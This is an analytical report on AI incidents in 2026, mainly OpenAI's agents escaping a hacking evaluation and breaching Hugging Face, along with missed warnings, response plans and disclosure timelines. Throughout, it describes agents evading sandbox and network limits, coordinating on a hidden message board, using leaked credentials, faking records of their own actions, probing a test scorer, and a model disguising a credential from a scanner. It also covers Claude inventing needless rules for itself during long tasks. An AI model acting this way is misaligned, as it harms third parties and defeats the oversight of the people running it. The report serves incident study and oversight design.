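A developer can detect an outage without its users' help. On 24 August 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 04:50 UTC. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the company posted a notice 16 minutes later, and the errors ended in under three hours. Software can count failed requests because they produce errors, but it counts a request that returns a poor answer as a success. Users may therefore notice a loss of quality first, and Anthropic credited them in both reviews with helping it find the faults.

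Users are better at noticing a decline than at identifying its cause, so a developer that disproves their explanation still has to account for what they observed. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes an analysis of more than 6,800 programming sessions by Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. Cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission unnecessarily rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that the change affected only the display. Anthropic's review later confirmed that quality had fallen, but for other reasons.

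Some measurements were more informative than others. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec found a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1, which is almost no decline.

Complaints can also have causes other than an operational fault. In November 2026, users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied the company had trained it to do so. He attributed some of the trouble to overcaution, in which Claude makes up extra rules for itself during long tasks and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. Restoring an earlier server configuration would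 not fix such a fault in the model's behaviour.

Users had reason to suspect that the degradation was deliberate. In June, Anthropic had limited the help that its Fable 5 model gave with some AI research, without telling users when the limits applied. It withdrew the hidden limits after two days and promised visible notices instead. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) largely blames this episode for the low trust in Anthropic among people working at the forefront of AI. He also warns that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, so a user can't settle the question by asking Claude whether it sabotaged the work. Hidden limits make complaints less useful for detecting faults, because without a visible notice neither users nor support staff can tell a fault from a policy.

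### What a developer can safely publish

Anthropic withheld technical details of the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers could have read them. It had much less reason for secrecy about its server faults, since nobody had caused them on purpose and knowing how a compiler dropped a token does not help anyone break in. The September review includes extracts of code. Other companies that use the same compiler can check for the same error, and Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers an example that reproduces it. Anthropic published the review a day before the date it gives for completing the routing fix on Bedrock. This carried little risk, but if a fault had switched off a safety filter, waiting until the fix had reached every platform would have been wiser.

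The main drawback of candour is the damage to the developer's reputation. Willison, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, welcomed the detail but thought that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken a notable hit. Delay can do more damage. Nolan writes that in spring 2026 Anthropic first implied that users were largely to blame, then said that it had made some of the changes for their benefit, and admitted the three mistakes only on 23 April. That was 50 days after the first change, whereas the 2025 review came 43 days after the first fault.

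LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers who rely on a tool like Claude Code need information during an incident, not only a detailed explanation weeks later. Before the cause is known, the company could tell customers that it is investigating reports of worse code since a certain date, so that they check their work more carefully. Even a clear notice has limits. Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning effort and made the setting easier to find, but most left it on medium.

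## Missed warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

When Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had many complaints but could not trace them to a cause. OpenAI's staff had more direct evidence of a problem in the summer of 2026. Three times in six weeks, they found AI agents getting past limits the company had set, and each time the agents kept working or soon resumed. Six days after the third discovery, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

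OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was running it with some of its models' safeguards turned off. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. They used leaked credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for ways to pass the test. Nobody had told them to do this, so it was a control incident.

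The main sources are OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and its shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left one another messages on a shared server and used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server, and a monitor raised an alert the next day | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
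| 4–6 July | The server failed under the agents' activity | Responders discovered the compromise and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access | Staff had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
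| 19–21 July | A monitor raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the runs, traced the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

### What an internal team saw in late May

The shared server was meant to let agents install software packages without connecting to the internet. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

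Some of the warnings were ambiguous. OpenAI trains its models to work in groups and gives them a tool for exchanging messages, so messages between agents were not alarming in themselves. Some training runs were also allowed to read web pages through a controlled service, so an unexpected connection could have been caused by a wrong setting. Models in training often look for shortcuts, and most that OpenAI finds are as simple as looking up an answer on a public website.

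OpenAI's wording suggests that the team recognised at the time that the internet access was forbidden. If so, the access was harder to dismiss, because an agent that goes online without permission has crossed a security boundary, whatever it does there. A cautious rule would have required the team to tell a named person, stop the affected runs until someone had found how the agents got online, and search other runs for the same behaviour.

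The search might have been the most useful step. On 26 May, during unrelated training work, agents used leaked user credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but a search could have revealed six weeks earlier that its agents would use other people's accounts.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security monitor alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

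That advice is easier to understand from the perspective of someone who regularly handles such alerts. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so scanning by one of them may have looked like part of the test, or what O'Brien and colleagues call a "benign positive". The responders may not have known that agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, since staff found the signs of this only on 5 July. To judge the advice fairly, an outsider would also need to know how many similar alerts the staff handled that month and how many were harmless.

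But the responders already knew enough to doubt the benign explanation, because the company's own package server was not the target of the approved hacking test. Under a cautious rule, they would have treated any use of infrastructure outside the test as a breach of its boundary and paused the run while someone inspected the server. An inspector could well have found the administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening.

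OpenAI does not say, by name or role, who could have stopped the run. It writes that the on-call staff "advised", which suggests that the decision was someone else's. If nobody was clearly responsible for the decision, the advice would have settled it, because a run continues until somebody stops it.

Missing a real warning would cost far more than stopping an evaluation needlessly. Experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Suppose that a needless stop costs $50,000 and that stopping would prevent the breach. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever more than one alert in 80 would lead to a $4 million investigation, or one in 300 to a $15 million one. Staff would have to be about 99 per cent sure that an alert was harmless before letting the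 run continue, even without counting the damage to Hugging Face. Nobody had these figures in June, but a developer can make a rough estimate in advance so that the person on call does not have to weigh the costs alone.

### The compromise of 5 July and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the shared server, which failed. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, software that the agents had installed, and settings that had been changed. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

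This time the evidence was clear, and the responders knew that someone or something had taken full control of an internal server. They fixed the vulnerability, removed the shared credential and restored the service. This is a normal response to a human intruder because it locks them out, but this intruder was OpenAI's own research model, and OpenAI gave it more hacking tasks on the rebuilt system.

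According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were coordinating. Yet the on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen an agent using it in May. This information should have raised questions about the model, but it had not reached those leaders. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect.

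Rebuilding the server also left the model unchanged. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet. After the breach, OpenAI studied one of the training runs behind the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded them. Staff could not have known about this trend on 7 July, but they could have asked whether the model was likely to try again.

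There was already some evidence that agents would try to reach outside addresses. On 6 July, less than twelve hours after the rebuilt server came online, it rejected three such attempts. OpenAI lists them in its timeline but doesn't say whether anyone saw them at the time. The US agencies later told developers to keep rejected actions of this kind as evidence.

A cautious rule would have required a named person to decide separately whether to restart, after seeing the results of a test in which the model attacked the new server in a setting where success could do no harm. The rule would also have required monitors that read agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was already using such monitors on much of its other work. Instead, agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart.

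### How OpenAI learned of the breach

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's staff did not notice the attack, but Hugging Face did and disclosed it on 16 July.

Whether OpenAI missed another warning at this point is debatable. Hugging Face had found that the intruder was an AI agent, and OpenAI knew that its own agents had recently taken over a server. But many organisations run capable agents, and OpenAI's leaders had reason to think they had fixed the problem. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only about its own data. A cautious rule would require any developer that runs hacking tests to check its agents' outgoing traffic whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified agent. Hugging Face also had a clue to where the agent came from, because its investigation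 had turned up the name of OpenAI's server.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach was about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's own research systems. A monitor detected this at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of the machines behind the test environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have learned of its role in the breach from Hugging Face.

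On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and this overlap helped link the two investigations. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role the same day. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

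OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with the research model's family, but they then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. To stop a model quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of everywhere it is running.

### An internal model that OpenAI did pause

OpenAI had handled a smaller problem much better earlier that summer. It described the case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, the day staff linked the company's agents to the breach. The case involved an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. A limited group of employees was using it under monitoring.

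In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. The GitHub post was strictly an incident rather than a near miss, but it did little harm and gave OpenAI a warning of what the model might do with more at stake.

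OpenAI suspended access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause it. Staff then re-ran a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

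At least one of those severity judgements is questionable. The model had issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI may have graded the case low only because no harm followed, or for a better reason, such as that the command could affect only one machine.

These events changed OpenAI's practice and the signals of May and June did not, perhaps partly because the settings differed. Employees were using the long-running model and could see that it was going against their instructions, and OpenAI only had to withdraw it from a small group of users. In the training and evaluation runs, different teams each saw part of the problem, and stopping a run would have delayed research.

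OpenAI also applied the lesson too narrowly. It had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so it had probably built the new monitor by the time of the ExploitGym restart. But OpenAI said it intentionally left these safeguards off in ExploitGym because the purpose was to test hacking ability. That is a good reason to stop a model from refusing hacking tasks, but not to do without a monitor that could pause an agent when it leaves the test.

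### The new response plan

In August, OpenAI announced that it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

| Planned change | What it covers | When it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Behaviour that requires escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, or defeating another organisation's security; each severity level has its own response | Late May, when the internal team saw coordination and forbidden internet access |
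| Escalation | How staff assess and pass on a warning, whether it comes from a monitor or an employee | After 27 June, when the on-call staff's findings did not reach the leaders |
| Named owners | Which security, safety and other teams must take part | 5 July, when the response concentrated on the server and not the model |
| Decision rights | Who may pause or end work, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties, and approve a restart | 27 June and 7 July |

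The plan closely matches the failures, but it was still unfinished in August. OpenAI had not published the severity levels or named the roles that would hold each power.

OpenAI already had two time limits for responding to concerning activity. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect the activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages security, safety and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

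The new pause rule would require staff to justify continuing a run, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. The words "false positive" may leave a loophole, because the June alert was accurate and the responders still did not think it required a stop. OpenAI should make clear that an accurate alert with a harmless-sounding explanation is not a false positive.

The July timeline gives a rough idea of how much the limits would achieve. If they had covered the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. But the limits would have been too slow to prevent some steps of the breach itself. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board only 26 minutes after the first disclosure of its internal configuration. This is a good argument for the automatic shutdowns that OpenAI describes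 as its eventual goal.

### Would current monitoring have warned OpenAI a day earlier?

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". These monitors examine a model's written reasoning and its actions. Before the breach, they covered many large training runs and most internal programming work, but not the ExploitGym evaluations.

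The claim is plausible because agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky. They had also been on the internet for more than three days before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so monitoring could have detected something well before then. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the page.

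But the test that supports the claim may have been too easy. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour in this incident. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, their success on the July records is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitors would page staff over false alarms.

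Staff had already seen signs of trouble about 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach, so an earlier page would also not have been OpenAI's first warning. A page on 9 July would have prevented the breach only if the person who received it had stopped the run. Even if stopping it had taken several hours, the run would have ended a day or so before the agents entered Hugging Face. The claim is therefore most convincing if the monitors and the new pause rule work together.

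OpenAI made another claim about what would have prevented the breach on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's belief that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have been enough. This may be true, but those safeguards block dangerous hacking requests, so they would have interfered with the evaluation. OpenAI still has to find a way to test hacking ability safely without them.

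In early experiments, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But when many agents are running, even a small tendency can result in some attacks. If 1,000 agents each had a 50 per cent chance of attacking, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about five attackers, and in July a single agent's message was enough to draw in others.

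### The pauses of July and August

After the breach, OpenAI immediately paused work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access in its research clusters, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then checked each workload before letting it resume. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind the breach.

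On 7 August OpenAI also paused any internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking capabilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, two days after publishing the technical report.

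It is unclear how much the breach contributed to these pauses. OpenAI cited both the breach and Astra's capabilities, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. The company's safety framework already required stronger safeguards for a model like Astra, so it would have had to slow some of this work even without the breach.

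The breach exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which the company has since closed. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### The escape of 20 September

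On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, another agent got around its network restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent's training task was to find information about a blogger using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly told it that Paris is the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions.

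This time the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The pause rule for the most severe alerts would have allowed 30 minutes.

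OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe enough to carry out, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the model's access, but this was of little use because the run continued. A drill on a dummy run could have revealed that the automatic shutdown did not work. The automatic shutdown may even have delayed the manual stop, because people have less reason to end a run themselves when they expect software to do it.

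OpenAI responded much more cautiously than it had in June. It abandoned training of that model, even though the reward signal was already penalising the behaviour. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. OpenAI linked the pause to this event in its incident report, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The nineteen messages to a chatbot led to a wider halt than the takeover of an internal server had in early July. OpenAI must have lifted at least part of the pause by 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

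### What OpenAI has not explained

The technical report of 26 August concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the warnings. In the report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post it writes that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to the difference, since only "should" implies that someone made a mistake.

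The commentary is even more critical of the observation in late May, because the internal team had seen the behaviour and it was not something to "shrug off". That may be too harsh on the team, which could have reported the problem to someone who failed to act. OpenAI's account leaves several such questions open:

- Whom did the team tell in late May, and what did those people do?
- Which rule did the on-call staff apply on 27 June, and who made the final decision?
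- Why had their findings about the message board not reached the leaders by 5 July?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and on what evidence?

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the prompt OpenAI gave the agents is also missing. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a developer can change. Seeing the wording would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI had clearly told its agents to stay inside the test, which Anthropic failed to do in its capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the prompt.

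Outside investigators have not filled these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so their published review does not cover the decisions of May and June. OpenAI could answer most of the questions by describing roles and decisions without naming any employee. These answers would also help its staff, who need to know what to do with the next warning and what will happen after they report it.

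## Who was told what after the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's staff were not the only people who needed answers about the July 2026 breach. Hugging Face had to find out which credentials the agents had taken, and other developers had to check whether their own tests had the same weakness. Governments, investors and the public had different questions again. A single document could hardly serve all of them, because an affected party needs a few facts within hours, while a full explanation takes weeks and may contain details that would help an attacker. A reasonable division would look like this:

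| Audience | What it needs | How soon | What the developer may have to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | What the agent reached, when, with which credentials, and whom to contact | Within hours of a credible suspicion, before anyone knows the cause | Information about other affected parties |
| Governments | Whether the harm could spread, whether public systems are involved, and what the developer has stopped | At the same time as affected parties if others are still at risk | Very little in private, apart from personal data that the case does not require |
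| Technical peers | How the agent got out and which safeguards failed | A short warning within days and a full analysis within weeks | Software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed |
| Investors | Likely costs, delays and lawsuits | Once the developer can tell that the effect is significant, and all investors at once | Commercial details that do not change the overall picture |
| The public | Whether people are at risk, what they should do, and who was responsible | At once if people need to act, otherwise after affected parties have secured their systems | Names of victims who want privacy, and instructions that others could copy |

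### Six weeks of accounts of the Hugging Face breach

Between 16 July and 26 August, the companies and their outside reviewers told the story in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first notice | An AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI's notice | The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards |
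| 27 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline | The agents took about 17,600 actions, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI's updates | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and outside reviewers were at work |
| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July |
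| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and shorter post | Staff had seen warnings before the breach |
| 26 August | Review by METR and Redwood Research | Why the agents joined the attack and how they worked together |

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after cutting the agents off. The company said it did not yet know which model was behind the attack or whether the agents had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, gave them an address for questions, and said it had gone to law enforcement. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks this was the right level of certainty for a first notice. Waiting for the full timeline would have left users without the advice for another eleven days.

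The notice also advised other defenders to have an AI model with published weights ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Other companies could act on this advice immediately, and it gave attackers nothing new. Hugging Face's responders had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

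OpenAI's first notice made clear who was responsible but left technical peers with many questions. According to Fortune (2026), AI executives publicly pressed the company for details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Some of the delay in releasing details was justified, because the maker of the software that the agents had exploited was still working on a fix. For that reason, OpenAI described the software on 21 July without naming it, then identified it as Artifactory a week later.

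Other parts of the notice were misleading. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally", and a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. The August report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned agents inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI also called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. On 28 July the company explained that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

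The agents' motive took longer to establish. Both companies initially thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret text that proved success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in August and added that its scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

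This correction means that other developers need to do more than hide the answers better, which might have been enough if the agents had simply wanted the answers. Developers also need to find broken or impossible tasks and teach their models to stop and report them, because 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

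Errors about third parties can cause further harm. After Hugging Face published its timeline, press reports described the cloud company Modal as another victim. Hugging Face then edited its post, "quietly" according to Forlini, to explain that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact. OpenAI dated its updates, so returning readers could see what was new. Developers can avoid some of these errors by letting affected parties check the sentences about them before publication.

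The two companies also held different parts of the evidence. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company reconstructed the attack from its own logs and from records it recovered from the agents' outside base. OpenAI had the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its August accounts record that an agent copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The data's owner would need to know this and could not learn it from the number of datasets the agents reached.

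The Black Hat talk was the first of OpenAI's accounts to go back to May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses the video of the talk to build a timeline, which lists deleting the agents' messages among OpenAI's responses to the server failure of early July. This could suggest that staff had understood the message board and removed it. Three weeks later, OpenAI clarified that the deletion was only a side effect of rebuilding the server.

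### What the independent review could and could not check

Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also learned to fake entries in the records of their own actions. The researchers found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but these entries were all small tests and easy to spot.

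The review describes some of what OpenAI had told the agents. In the prompt, OpenAI instructed them to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. These instructions limit how an agent may solve its task, but they do not tell it to stay out of other companies' systems.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read was from 7 July or later. Those dates excluded the May warnings and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's investigation and planned corrections.

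The day before it reached the agreement, METR published a proposal for broader investigations, in which independent researchers would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's corrections would work. The Decoder reports that METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months and thought narrower ones would also be useful for establishing basic facts sooner. The review of the Hugging Face breach was one of these narrower investigations.

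OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except the description of the review's scope and terms. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they mark. One marked cut covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. Those details may be a legitimate trade secret, but they are also what another developer would most want to know to avoid training a similar model. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version.

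The researchers depended on OpenAI for their data, but they checked how complete it was. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

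Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Even at an average of only a million tokens each, the 1,300 or so transcripts would have contained about a billion words, which three people reading 250 words a minute would have needed about eleven working years each to finish. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. For this reason, the US guidance of October 2026 recommends cross-checks by models from another family.

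METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also discloses that its staff knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. The review is good evidence of how the agents behaved but provides none about how OpenAI's managers behaved, so the researchers' silence on that subject does not imply approval.

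### Slow discovery and slow notification

Hugging Face noticed its intruder without OpenAI's help. Other affected parties had to wait for the developer to discover what its agent had done and then to tell them. Developers can discover such incidents sooner with better monitoring and searches of old records, and they can notify affected parties sooner if they have prepared notices and a person with the authority to send them.

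| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer discovered it | Developer told the affected party | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October | 9 October, from Anthropic |
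| An Anthropic model filed US visa forms | May and August | Unclear | Unclear | October, from Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | About 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September, from Google after a newspaper's inquiry |

The Philadelphia case is the clearest example of slow discovery. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

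Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it, according to TechRadar. The police heard in early October, so notifying them took at most 11 more days. Almost all of the delay was in detection, so notifying the police faster would have changed little.

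If Anthropic had noticed in May that its model was filing visa applications, it could have prevented the ones filed in August. Hoefer reports that Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

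In the Medicare case, the public dates do not separate the two delays. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal that publishes statistics on Australian health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told Australia 84 days later. Two weeks after that, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public after a phone call with Sam Altman. The government said the agent had reached no personal information. Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

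Whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or slow to notify others depends on when it found the breach. If it did so during the review it began after linking its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, it took at least 32 of the 84 days to discover the breach and at most 52 to give notice. If it found the breach only in September, discovery took nearly all of that time. A developer can settle such questions by including the date of discovery in its notice.

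Even less is known about Google's case. Gemini breached three companies, guessing a password at one and finding credentials for the other two in a public repository. Google confirmed the breaches about four months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It may have told the companies privately long before then, so the date of its public statement doesn't show that they heard late. The timing does suggest that the public would have waited longer if the newspaper hadn't asked.

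The October disclosures alarmed the US government as both an affected party and a supervisor. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to immediately report such incidents and repair any damage. A senior defence official is designing the process.

If "immediately" means immediately after discovery, the Philadelphia police would have been told only a few days sooner under the rule. The rule could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, since they would only have to report the ones they found. A rule on prompt notice therefore also needs a rule on monitoring.

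### How one company's incident led others to search

After OpenAI's notice of 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. They involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

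That is about one run in 23,500, so a spot check would probably have missed them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36 per cent chance. The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, they might never have known about it.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed had involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test by Irregular and hacked another company. Irregular said the cause was the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

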